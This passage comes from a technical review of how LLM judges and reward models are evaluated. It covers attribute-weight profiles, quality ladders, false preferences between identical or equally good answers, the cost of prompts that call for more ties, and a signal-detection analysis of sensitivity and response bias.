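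Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with measurements of enough other features in the trained chatbot to rule out substitution. Such measurements require a list of features to watch, and the five in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study do not include confidence. Software can help extend the list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated candidate explanations for a reward model's choices on 50 pairs of answers and kept those that held up when tested on altered answers. Six suspicious preferences remained, including one for prestigious-sounding language and one for uncertainty expressed in numbers.

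## Noticing an attribute and giving it weight: profiles of LLM judges

When a judge prefers a long, inaccurate answer to a short, accurate one, it may have missed the inaccuracy, or noticed it but given more weight to length. These faults need different fixes, but rewriting experiments can't distinguish them because they record only the verdict. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate them by asking each judge about individual attributes as well as the overall winner.

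The study covers 21 judges, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose the better answer in every pair. Each judge also compared the answers on 87 attributes, including verbosity, warmth, sycophancy and factual accuracy, in a separate call for each attribute and each order of the answers. These attribute comparisons took 182.7 million calls. Cao and colleagues did not edit the answers, which let them study many attributes at once but makes their results harder to interpret than an experimental effect.

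### From readings to weights

The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. For attribute k, the reading dₖ is +1 if the judge finds more of the attribute in answer A both times, −1 if it finds more in answer B both times, and 0 otherwise. A judge's *perception profile* lists the share of pairs with a nonzero reading for each attribute. Averaged over all judges, this share is 65% for verbosity, 40% for factual accuracy and 14% for sycophancy.

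Despite its name, this profile does not measure how accurately a judge perceives an attribute. A judge that always mistook the less accurate answer for the more accurate one would score 100%. Estimating d′ would require pairs in which the tester knows which answer has more of the attribute. The share also depends on the pairs tested. Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in length and perhaps seldom in flattery, so the low figure for sycophancy may be due to the answers rather than the judges. *What's In My Human Feedback?* similarly distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its human annotators express. The readings also cover only what a judge reports when asked, and finding out what its activations contain takes a probe.

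The second profile consists of weights. Cao and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts each judge's own overall choices from its readings, leaving out ties:

P(A chosen) = σ(b + Σₖ wₖdₖ).

The weight wₖ is large if the judge tends to choose the answer with more of attribute k when the other readings are the same, and b absorbs any general lean towards A. In its standard form, the fit minimises

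½ Σₖ wₖ² + C Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ(b + Σₖ wₖdᵢₖ))),

where yᵢ is +1 if the judge chose A in pair i and −1 if it chose B. The second sum penalises wrong predictions. The first, called L2 regularisation, pulls the weights towards zero, which stops two nearly identical attributes from receiving huge weights of opposite sign. Cao and colleagues set C to 1. With tens of thousands of pairs in the second sum, the pull is weak.

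For example, Gemma-4-31B has a weight of 0.52 for instruction adherence when the readings come from the majority of judges. Changing that reading from 0 to +1 multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^0.52, or about 1.7. The factor is the same whether A follows one more instruction than B or ten more, because a reading gives only the direction of the difference. The judges also reported sizes, but the study doesn't analyse them. These weights therefore can't be converted into a just-noticeable difference or an exchange rate such as words per factual error.

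### Stable weights, different judges

To check stability, Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data. The correlation r between the two sets of weights ranged from .837 to .973. Because each fit used only half the pairs, they applied the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the reliability of a fit to all of them, which gave .911 to .986. These comparisons exclude two small judges that chose the second answer about 80% of the time whatever the order.

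Different judges' weights correlated at only .609 on average. Estimation error does not explain the low correlation, since simulated judges with identical true weights correlated at .944. Differences in the readings do not explain it either, since the average correlation was .575 when Cao and colleagues gave every judge the majority's readings and refitted the weights. The refitted model still predicted 82% of each judge's choices.

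This stability holds for the mixture of 17 datasets. Within a single dataset, estimation error lowers the highest possible correlation to .78 for MT-Bench (4,000 pairs) and .19 for IF-RewardBench (807 pairs). A developer with a few hundred pairs is therefore unlikely to recover 87 weights.

The table shows five attributes, with values averaged over all 21 judges. Importance is an attribute's absolute weight relative to the judge's average attribute. The agreement column covers only pairs on which two judges chose different winners and both gave a reading.

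| Attribute | Pairs with a reading | Agreement between judges who chose different winners | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 12.6% | 91.5% | 5.4 |
| Final-answer correctness | 34.9% | 66.0% | 3.9 |
| Instruction adherence | 49.6% | 74.6% | 2.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 40.1% | 64.2% | 1.2 |
| Verbosity | 65.4% | 92.5% | 0.8 |

The idea that judges perceive attributes similarly but prioritize them differently fits verbosity well. Judges nearly always agree on which answer is wordier, yet their weights for verbosity vary 3.6 times as much as estimation error alone would produce. The idea fits factual accuracy badly, because when judges disagree about the winner, they also disagree over a third of the time about which answer is more accurate, compared with half the time if they chose at random.

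The study's main claim is that judges share a "hidden consensus", because judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute readings. That figure depends heavily on counting only readings that stayed the same when the order changed. Only 22% of the possible comparisons qualify, and counting every reading from the first order alone lowers agreement to 69.5%. The judges gave their overall verdicts in only one order, so those verdicts could not be filtered this way. On matched pairs without the filter, judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute readings and 76.7% of overall choices, so they agreed no more about attributes than about winners.

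Cao and colleagues give another argument that judges have different priorities. When two judges shared at least 20 readings on a pair of answers and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. With at least 40 shared readings, the figure is 7.5%. Some of this disagreement must come from position bias and call noise in the single overall verdict, but how much can't be estimated because the study has no repeated verdicts.

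### When the longer answer matches the label

The datasets also include labels for which answer is better, and Cao and colleagues calculated how often the better-labelled answer has more of a given attribute. Choosing the more verbose answer matches the labels 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset with AI-generated preferences, but 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks and include comparisons based on correctness. Choosing the more concise answer matches them 34% of the time in Nectar and 78% in PPE Best-of-K. Choosing the more correct answer matches the labels more than half the time in all 17 datasets.

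So a judge that always picked the longer answer would score well on Nectar and very badly on PPE Best-of-K. Verbosity is a proxy only for a particular quality in a particular set of answers, and in another set brevity may be the better guide. Before calling a judge's preference for length a bias, a tester has to check how length relates to the intended quality in the pairs being tested. High agreement with the labels isn't enough evidence, because the AI system that produced Nectar's labels may itself have favoured long answers.

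People's choices also vary in how strongly they are associated with a trait such as verbosity. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark which of two answers showed more of a trait, then compared the marks with human preferences. Their measure, *strength*, runs from −1 to 1 and is agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the answers. The strength for verbosity was .16 in data from Chatbot Arena. In the MultiPref dataset, it was .30 and .32 for two groups of experts and .37 for both groups of non-experts. If verbosity distinguished every pair, .16 would mean that people chose the wordier answer 58% of the time, and .37 would mean 68.5%. Findeis and colleagues call traits with positive strength "encouraged" but state that their results can only show correlation.

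To adapt judges to a dataset, Cao and colleagues fit the weights to the labels instead of to the judge's choices. Agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on average, and by 29 points on RM-Bench. They used only hard pairs from RM-Bench, in which the more elaborate answer is wrong, so the longer answer was right just 3.8% of the time. A judge could score well on these pairs by weighting against length and formatting, without getting any better at recognizing correct answers. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 4.0 points.

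### How a weight can land on the wrong attribute

In naturally occurring answers, attributes tend to vary together. For example, one question in the study is why a second batch of pancakes browns faster. The short answer gives one reason, that the pan is already hot, and the long answer adds leftover batter and the type of pan. On 76 of the 87 attributes, more judges rated the long answer higher than rated the short one higher. Fourteen of the 21 judges preferred the long answer overall, but no analysis of that pair could show whether they preferred it for its depth, organisation or length.

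A regression over many pairs can separate attributes that sometimes diverge, but it can still go wrong if it has better readings of one than of another. Imagine a judge that always chooses the more accurate answer and ignores length. The more accurate answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The length readings are always right. The accuracy readings are right only 70% of the time, because the judge answers the separate question about accuracy less reliably than it makes its choice. In 1,000 pairs, with A the more accurate answer in half of them and the reading errors unrelated to length, the expected data are:

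| Accuracy reading favours | Longer answer | Pairs | A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 310 | 280 (90%) |
| A | B | 190 | 70 (37%) |
| B | A | 190 | 120 (63%) |
| B | B | 310 | 30 (10%) |

Ignoring the small penalty, logistic regression gives accuracy a weight of ln(.7/.3) = 0.85 and length a weight of ln(.8/.2) = 1.39. Where the two readings conflict, the longer answer wins 63% of the time. An analyst would conclude that length influences this judge more than accuracy does, although length has no effect on its choices. As with the naive estimator, more data would not correct this error. If a tester rewrote the answers so that the more accurate one was longer in exactly half the pairs, the weight for length would be ln(.5/.5) = 0, even with the same poor accuracy readings.

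The 70% figure is invented, but in the real data, readings of factual accuracy are much patchier than readings of verbosity, as the first table shows. High reliability between halves of the data doesn't rule out misplaced weight, because both halves contain the same correlations and misplace the weight in the same way.

A milder problem remains even when the readings are good. If two attributes nearly always occur together, few pairs can separate their effects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated the effects of 24 features on 15,000 human preference comparisons. The estimates for explicit and implicit agreement with the user had the strongest negative correlation of any pair, so a higher estimate for one could be offset by a lower estimate for the other. The paper warns that these two effect sizes may be unreliable for this reason.

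A judge's overall impression of an answer may also affect how it assesses individual attributes. A judge that likes an answer for its length might afterwards report that it is more accurate. Judges who chose the same winner agreed on factual accuracy 87% of the time, compared with 64% for judges who chose different winners. That gap would appear if accuracy drove the verdict, as the regression assumes, but also if the overall impression influenced the assessment of accuracy.

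### Inconsistency and misalignment with people

Fitted weights can mislead even when every reading is correct. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that if some combinations of criteria are more common than others, a linear fit can reverse the order of importance of two criteria or find a difference where there is none. For example, soundness and novelty matter equally to a reviewer who gives a paper 1 if it is both sound and novel and 0 otherwise. If 30 papers are only sound, 10 are only novel and 10 are both, the best linear fit without a constant gives soundness a weight of 0.14 and novelty 0.43.

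Real reviewers combine criteria in this way to some extent. In 75,859 reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, one more point on a criterion added about 0.4 points to the overall rating when scores on the other criteria were low and about 1.2 when they were high. Kitch and Shah therefore drop the linear form and assume only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. Their algorithm fits such a function f and uses the data to determine how close to linear it should be.

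This allows them to separate two ways in which an LLM evaluator can differ from people. *Irreducible error* measures inconsistency. It is the average squared gap between the overall ratings y an evaluator gave and the best possible function of its own criterion scores x:

(1/N) min_f Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

*Preference misalignment* is the squared gap between the function fitted to people and the one fitted to the LLM, averaged over the criterion scores that people gave. Kitch and Shah applied both measures to reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, using roughly 27,800 reviews each from people, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each review includes scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall score from 1 to 10. Taking square roots converts the results to rating points.

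| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 0.321 | 1.139 | 1.251 |
| Square root, in points | 0.57 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Misalignment with people | 0.971 | 5.157 | – |
| Square root, in points | 0.99 | 2.27 | – |

Given the same criterion scores, Llama's ratings typically differ from the human reviewers' by more than two points. A check of consistency alone would not have shown this, because Llama is about as consistent as they are.

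The human figure combines each reviewer's inconsistency with disagreement between thousands of reviewers, so it is weak evidence of whether a single person is less consistent than GPT-4o. A low irreducible error also doesn't necessarily indicate a good evaluator, since one that rated every paper 6 would have an error of zero. GPT-4o used only part of the range of criterion scores, so its ratings may have been easier to fit, and some of its comparison with people may rely on interpolated values.

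Misalignment can also reflect leniency. An evaluator that weighed the criteria exactly as people do but added two points to every rating would have a misalignment of 4, not far below Llama's. In signal detection terms, this would be a shift in criterion, and subtracting two points from every rating would correct it. Comparing the slopes of the fitted functions as well as their heights would show how much of Llama's gap comes from leniency.

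The method suits criteria on which more is never worse. It does not suit length, because a judge may reward extra words up to a point and penalise them afterwards, and a function that can only rise would not show the drop.

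## A ladder of quality differences for LLM judges, and its correction

The attribute readings in Cao and colleagues' study show which way two answers differ but not by how much, and most rewriting experiments test only one size of difference. Measuring a threshold requires pairs whose difference in quality is known in advance and varies in steps. Usami, Hara and colleagues built such pairs for *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, posted in June 2026. They published a much longer version in October, correcting one of the main figures and withdrawing one of the conclusions.

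### Ten tasks with nested answers

A *quality ladder* is a set of answers built so that each differs from the next by one known step of the intended quality. Usami and colleagues built ladders for ten tasks, each with a checklist of five requirements. The lowest answer meets none of the requirements, the next meets the first, the one above that meets the first two, and so on up to the highest, which meets all five. For example, a meeting invitation might have to give the date, the place, the agenda, a deadline for replies and a contact. The answer that meets three requirements would give the date, the place and the agenda.

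The higher answer meets every requirement the lower one meets, so nobody has to decide whether an agenda matters more than a contact. But this nesting makes the higher answer better only by the checklist, and a reader might still prefer a graceful invitation without a contact to a clumsy one with it. Some steps may be easier to notice than others, and a result for "one step" averages over all five. The comparison also needs to control for length, because meeting an extra requirement tends to take more words.

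Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could choose the first answer, the second or a tie. Each task has six answers, which form five pairs one step apart but only one pair five steps apart. Ten tasks and two orders therefore give 100 calls at one step and 20 at five. *Target sensitivity* here is the share of calls in which the judge chose the better answer, not d′. A tie counts as a miss. The 75% threshold is the smallest tested gap at which this share reaches .75.

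| Judge | Better answer chosen, one step | Better answer chosen, five steps | 75% threshold, in requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .610 | 1.000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 1.000 | at most 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | .940 | 1.000 | at most 1 |

All three are open-weight models from 2024 and far behind current ones. The 100 calls are not independent, because they come from only ten tasks and each pair appears twice, so the October version treats the task as the unit of sampling. If the calls were independent, the 95% interval for Llama's .610 would run from .51 to .70.

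### Thresholds below the smallest step

For the two Qwen judges, the ladder gives only an upper limit. Both already exceed .75 at one step, so their thresholds are *left-censored*, meaning they lie somewhere between zero and one requirement. The ladder is too coarse for these judges, since one's threshold could be five times the other's and both would be recorded as "at most 1".

Fitting a curve does not solve the problem. A logistic curve that passes through .50 at zero and .94 at one step has a slope of ln(.94/.06) = 2.75, which would put Qwen2.5-32B's threshold at 1.10/2.75 = 0.4 requirements. But the judge was never tested on a pair that differed by 0.4 requirements, so this estimate depends on the assumed curve shape. For Qwen2.5-14B, which was right in all 100 calls, every sufficiently steep curve fits equally well. Usami and colleagues plan to add steps smaller than one requirement.

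The opposite problem occurs at the top of the ladder, where every judge was right in all 20 calls at five steps and the paper lists a d′ of 3.38 for each. Adding one success and one failure to keep d′ finite gives this value, since 2z(21/22) = 3.38. A perfect record over more calls would give a higher d′.

### Splitting preferences between equally good answers

The study also included 60 pairs of answers that meet the same checklist requirements in different words, so the judge should declare a tie. Llama named a winner in all 120 calls, Qwen2.5-14B in 99.2% and Qwen2.5-32B in 25.8%.

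Usami and colleagues split these false preferences by comparing the two orders of each pair. A *stable* preference means that the same answer won both times. A *positional* one means that the same slot won both times, whichever answer was in it. A *one-sided* one means that the judge named a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. The overall rate follows from the shares of pairs in each class:

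false-preference rate = stable + positional + ½ × one-sided.

The ½ is there because only one of the two calls in a one-sided pair names a winner.

| Judge | Stable | Positional | One-sided | Tie in both orders | False-preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | .992 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | .258 |

Llama and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same rate for different reasons. Llama's choices between equal answers depend almost entirely on position. Qwen2.5-14B had 32 positional pairs and 27 stable pairs, which suggest a preference for particular wordings. These counts are weak evidence of any real preference, because a judge that chose at random on every call would be expected to produce 30 of each. Counting how many of the 32 positional pairs went to the first slot would be more informative, since a position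 bias would favor one slot, unlike random choice.

Phi-4, the judge in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), does have such a bias. It compared continuations of web texts in both orders. It chose the continuation shown first in 58.1% of calls, and its two verdicts agreed in 77.3% of matches. These figures imply that in about six in seven conflicts, the judge chose whichever continuation came first both times. The study scored every conflict as a tie, so 22.8% of matches ended in ties, although the judge answered "about equally good" in only 0.3% of calls. The tie rate alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the judge often rated continuations as equal.

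Position seems to decide an LLM judge's choice when the quality difference is too small to do so. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models choose the more relevant of two passages with known relevance grades. Order caused ties in 24% to over 45% of pairs, depending on the model. These order conflicts became more common as the grades moved closer together, while consistent choices of the worse passage stayed rare.

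This makes Llama's threshold harder to interpret. A judge could count requirements perfectly but credit the first answer with three and a half extra ones. At gaps of one to three requirements, it would be right only when the better answer came first, so it would score 50%. At a gap of four, it would score 100%. Its threshold would therefore be four requirements, the same as Llama's, even though it detects every one. Llama may be a milder case, given its 58 positional pairs. A separate curve for each order would show how much of the threshold comes from position bias and how much from poor discrimination.

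### Identical answers and the 66.7% figure

A simpler test for false preferences is to show the judge the same answer twice. Usami and colleagues call a preference between exact duplicates *dark current*, after the small signal that a light sensor produces in darkness. The June version reported a rate of 66.7% (80 of 120 calls) for Llama and 0% for both Qwen judges.

The October version separates the 120 calls by type of input. In 40 calls both answers were empty, in 40 both were only whitespace, and in 40 both contained the same ordinary text. Llama named a winner in all 80 calls with blank answers and in none of the 40 with text, so the 66.7% was the proportion of blank inputs in the test. If only 10 of the 120 calls had had blank answers, the same judge would have scored 8.3%.

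The 80 blank calls amount to little more than two observations, because the temperature was zero and the 40 calls with empty answers all repeated one prompt, while the 40 with whitespace repeated another. The fault matters in practice only if a system sends blank answers to the judge instead of rejecting them first. The zero out of 40 for ordinary text is not conclusive either, because a true rate of up to about 7% would be compatible with it at the usual 95% level.

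Passing this test is also not very hard, because it is much easier to see that two texts are the same than to judge that their differences do not matter. Llama declared a tie on every pair of identical texts but on none of the equally good pairs with different wording. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar contrast with stronger judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie in all 1,200 comparisons of identical answers, and DeepSeek V4-Flash in all 400. But when two answers had the same content and only one displayed citations, each judge chose the one with citations about half the time.

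People do worse on identical pairs. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008), a majority of consumers stated a preference between crisps, orange juices and cookies that were meant to be identical, even though they could answer "no preference". Food researchers therefore do not assume a baseline of zero. Some estimate how often people state a preference between identical samples of a type of product, call this rate the *identicality norm*, and compare the results for real pairs with it. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) showed that the test first proposed for this comparison produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. A baseline from 40 calls to a judge needs the same caution. Equally good answers in different words would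 also be a more relevant baseline for a judge than exact duplicates.

Such a baseline requires proof that two different answers are equally good. Usami and colleagues obtained it for 96 short programming items, based on eight templates, by running two differently written correct solutions on every permitted input. Three other judges, Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, rated all 96 equivalent pairs as ties in both orders. They could still distinguish correct programs from faulty ones. Qwen3.8 chose the correct program about 96% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b chose it every time. The programs were simple, and the prompt instructed the judges to ignore style, length and efficiency, so a judge of essays may not do as well.

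### The cost of telling a judge to declare more ties

A tester who finds false preferences can instruct the judge to declare a tie more often. Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a strict prompt to declare a tie whenever answers differed only in wording, style, fluency, verbosity or surface form. The model's false-preference rate on equally good answers fell from .258 to 0, but its sensitivity to one-step differences in quality also fell, from .940 to .500. All the misses were ties. The model still judged every five-step difference correctly.

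The June version took this as a change of criterion without a loss of resolution, the ability to tell answers apart. The October version withdraws the claim, because the strict prompt was tested at only two points on the ladder. Those two points fit very different curves. Take σ(β(Δ − 1)) as the probability of choosing the better answer, where Δ is the gap in requirements. Both curves below pass through the observed .500 at one step:

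| Gap in requirements | Same slope as before, shifted by one requirement (β = 2.75) | Much flatter curve (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .50 |
| 2 | .94 | .68 |
| 3 | .996 | .82 |
| 4 | >.999 | .90 |
| 5 | >.999 | .95 |

The first curve describes a judge that has only become more cautious, while the second describes one that has also become worse at telling answers apart. If the calls were independent, a judge following the second curve would still get 20 out of 20 right at five steps about 38% of the time, so the observed result cannot rule that curve out. Tests at two and three steps would easily separate the curves.

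Usami and colleagues now say that, even with those tests, the claim of unchanged resolution needs an *equivalence test*, in which the whole confidence interval for the change in slope must lie within a margin fixed beforehand, such as 20%.

Zhao and colleagues kept the quality gap fixed and varied the instruction instead. They wrote 100 pairs of answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Both answers in each pair were correct, but the plain one gave the full chain of evidence, while the other displayed citations and left out or weakened a step. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. The table shows how often, in percent, each judge preferred the plain answer under five increasingly strict instructions.

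| Judge | Choose the better answer | Citations may be superficial | Ignore citation format | Correctness first | Tie if the final answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 97.5 | 91 | 71.5 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79 | 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 99.5 | 97 | 43 | 52 |

Almost all the lost choices became ties. The last column is weak evidence about ability, because that instruction explicitly requires a tie on such pairs and GPT-5.5 followed it. The "correctness first" column is more informative. That instruction lets the judge use completeness of evidence to choose between two correct answers, yet Claude declared a tie in 28.5% of calls and Gemma in 57%.

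The stricter instructions also worked as intended on pairs with the same content. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 85.8% of these pairs when given no warning, and in none under the strictest instruction. A tester who checked only these pairs would have concluded that the correction was a complete success. Whether a tie is an error depends on the pair. On another set of 100 pairs, where the plain answer was only slightly more specific, the judges' frequent ties were reasonable, since at least one annotator declared a tie in 96% of cases.

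Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost choices by using two calls. The first strips out the citations and lists each answer's claims, reasoning and missing support, and the second compares the lists. The judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of calls. A list that records missing support may already contain the verdict, so this result does not prove that the second call discriminates well. The procedure costs more than five times as much as a single call.

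Some ties come from the response scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a 0–100 scale but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs received equal scores. A direct comparison of 7,000 pairs suggested that many of these ties came from the coarse scores rather than an inability to tell the answers apart. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect in their consumers, who stated the fewest false preferences on a six-point scale because it had fewer categories.

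Neither Usami and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested several instructions at several quality gaps. Doing so would give one curve per instruction and show directly whether stricter wording shifts the curve or flattens it.

### Follow-ups on benchmark answers

Usami and colleagues next used answers from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels one answer to a prompt as better than others. They took 17 prompts from each of six subsets, 102 in all. Each judge compared the preferred answer with an exact copy and with a rejected answer whose length differed by at most 20 words and at most 25%. A judge passed if its false-preference rate on the copies was below 5% and the lower 95% bound on its rate of choosing the preferred answer was at least .75.

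Neither of the first two judges ever named a winner between copies, under either prompt. Their choices between different answers, from 204 calls per row, were as follows:

| Judge and prompt | Preferred answer | Tie | Rejected answer | Share correct | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | .824 | .779 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | .588 | .539 |
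| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | .873 | .833 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | .794 | .745 |

One of Qwen2.5-32B's responses to the strict prompt was invalid. Both judges passed with the neutral prompt and failed with the strict one, though Qwen3.6-35B failed by only .005. For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt removed 19 wrong choices but also 48 right ones. Its share correct fell from .873 to .461 in one order but only from .775 to .716 in the other, so the prompt may have changed the judge's position bias as well as its caution. Qwen3.6-35B made five more wrong choices under the strict prompt. Caution alone should turn choices into ties, not errors, but a difference of five could be chance.

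The strict prompt did little harm to two further judges on the same test. One, gpt-oss-120b, chose the preferred answer 89% of the time under the neutral prompt but named a winner in two of the 102 pairs of copies. That is an observed rate of 2%, but the upper bound is 6%, so the judge missed the pass mark, and its true rate could be above or below 5%.

The last extension used 485 new prompts and one judge, Qwen3.5-35B. The judge never named a winner between copies, and it chose the preferred answer in 836 of 970 calls with the neutral prompt and 773 with the strict one. Both results pass. The judge did much worse on the subset that tests following precise instructions, where it chose the preferred answer in 91 of 154 calls with the neutral prompt and 58 with the strict one. That strict figure is 37.7%, compared with 87.6% across the other five subsets. This subset supplies about a sixth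 of the calls but accounts for more than half of the drop in preferred choices from the neutral prompt to the strict one.

The wording of the strict prompt may explain the drop. Precise instructions often concern form, such as the number of paragraphs or a word to avoid, and the strict prompt tells the judge to declare a tie when answers differ only in form. The judge may have ignored the differences that made one answer better. The total of 96 remaining calls does not separate ties from wrong choices, so it cannot confirm this.

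For the same reason, Usami and colleagues do not treat a stable preference between answers with equal checklist scores as a fault in itself, though it is a fault if the tester has declared that only the checklist counts. For example, if the user asked for exactly three paragraphs, a judge that takes paragraph breaks into account is responding to the intended quality.

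## Separating sensitivity from response bias in language model answers

Usami and colleagues' data could not show whether a strict tie prompt made a judge more cautious or less able to tell answers apart. Psychologists separate these effects by changing something that should affect only bias, such as the payment for a correct "yes", and checking that sensitivity stays the same. Two 2026 studies ran such checks on language models, but neither tested a reward model or a judge choosing between two answers, so the results apply to preference judgments only by analogy.

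### Temperature as a substitute for payment

Cacioli asked three small open models 8,000 quiz questions at each of seven temperatures, which produced 168,000 answers. Two of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, are chat models, and the third, Llama-3-8B-Base, is a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text.

Each question is a trial. It counts as a signal trial if the model answers correctly and as a no-signal trial if it answers wrongly. The evidence is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer,

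(1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where L is the number of tokens. A cut-off on this scale serves as the criterion. A correct answer above the cut-off is a hit, and a wrong one above it is a false alarm. Sliding the cut-off along the scale traces the *ROC curve*, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has more evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of .5 is chance, and the value does not depend on any single cut-off.

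Temperature, T, determines how a model turns the raw score zᵢ of each possible next token into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the token with the highest score, and at a high temperature it spreads its choices across more tokens. Temperature does not change the raw scores, just as a payment scheme does not change a listener's hearing. Cacioli therefore predicted, before collecting the data, that temperature would change c while AUC stayed constant to within .016.

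The prediction failed. The table shows the results for TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets.

| Model | AUC at T = 0.1 | AUC at T = 2 | c at T = 0.1 | c at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | .738 | .809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .620 | .764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | .751 | .857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

AUC rose by .071 to .146 at high temperatures across the six combinations of model and question set. Accuracy fell in every combination, and the base model's fell from 59.2% to 33.6% on TriviaQA, so the rise in AUC did not come from greater knowledge of the answers.

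The analogy fails because temperature changes the answer itself, whereas a listener on a new payment scheme still hears the same sounds. At a higher temperature, a model often writes a different answer. Because correctness defines the type of trial, the same question can change from a signal trial to a no-signal trial. For the base model, the fall in accuracy means that at least 1,280 of the 5,000 TriviaQA questions did so. Many of the new errors are probably unlikely tokens drawn by chance, whose low log-probability makes them easy to separate from correct answers, which would raise AUC. A judge that compares two finished answers and replies with one word avoids this problem, because temperature affects only the choice of that word.

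The shift in c is also hard to interpret. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which reanalyses the same answers and adds a fourth model, Cacioli (2026) acknowledges that open-ended questions involve no choice between two responses. The model always answers, so the analyst has to set the cut-offs. The March study set them from the answers at temperature 1 and kept them for the other temperatures. Sampling at a higher temperature produces less probable answers, so more of them fall below a fixed cut-off and c rises, even though the model has made no decision about confidence. Dong and colleagues also note that such a criterion is hard to compare between models because it lies on each model's own confidence scale.

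Cacioli also tried to shift the criterion, c, with instructions. A cautious system prompt made the two chat models refuse 10.6% and 8.0% of questions. The prompt shifted c by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, so it did not isolate the criterion any better than the strict tie prompts did.

### What unequal spreads do to d′

To test the assumption of equal spreads behind the simple d′, an analyst computes H and F at many cut-offs and plots z(H) against z(F). If the evidence follows two bell curves, the points lie on a straight line,

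z(H) = a + s·z(F),

whose slope s is the spread on no-signal trials divided by the spread on signal trials. A slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more for correct answers than for wrong ones. Subtracting z(F) from both sides gives

d′ = a − (1 − s)·z(F),

which depends on the cut-off unless s is 1. The usual replacement is

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)],

which has the same value at every cut-off and satisfies AUC = Φ(dₐ/√2). (The March paper prints this formula with s multiplying z(H), which is correct only for the inverse ratio.) With a = 1.2 and s = .6, for example:

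| Cut-off | F | H | Simple d′ | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | .50 | .88 | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| Medium | .16 | .73 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| Strict | .02 | .50 | 2.00 | 1.46 |

A tester who computed the simple d′ before and after changing the prompt could report a sensitivity gain of 0.80 even though the change had only made the judge's response criterion more conservative.

How much this matters in practice depends on the slope, and Cacioli's estimates of it are unstable. The March study reports slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions. But when Cacioli fitted the two bell curves directly, the same ratio came out above 1 for the base model, at 1.17 and 1.38 on the two question sets. The reanalysis agrees with the direct fit:

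| Model (TriviaQA, T = 1) | Slope, March | Slope, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | .63 | .91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .57 | .78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | .78 | 1.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | – | 1.01 |

The claim about all 42 conditions therefore does not hold up. Unequal spreads occur, but their size and direction vary by model, and they seem to depend on how the analyst bins the evidence. With a slope of .91, the three cut-offs in the example would give d′ values of 1.20, 1.29 and 1.38, a much smaller error. A preference tester can estimate the slope only with graded evidence, such as a confidence rating or the log-odds of the two possible verdicts, because any slope fits a single pair of H and F values.

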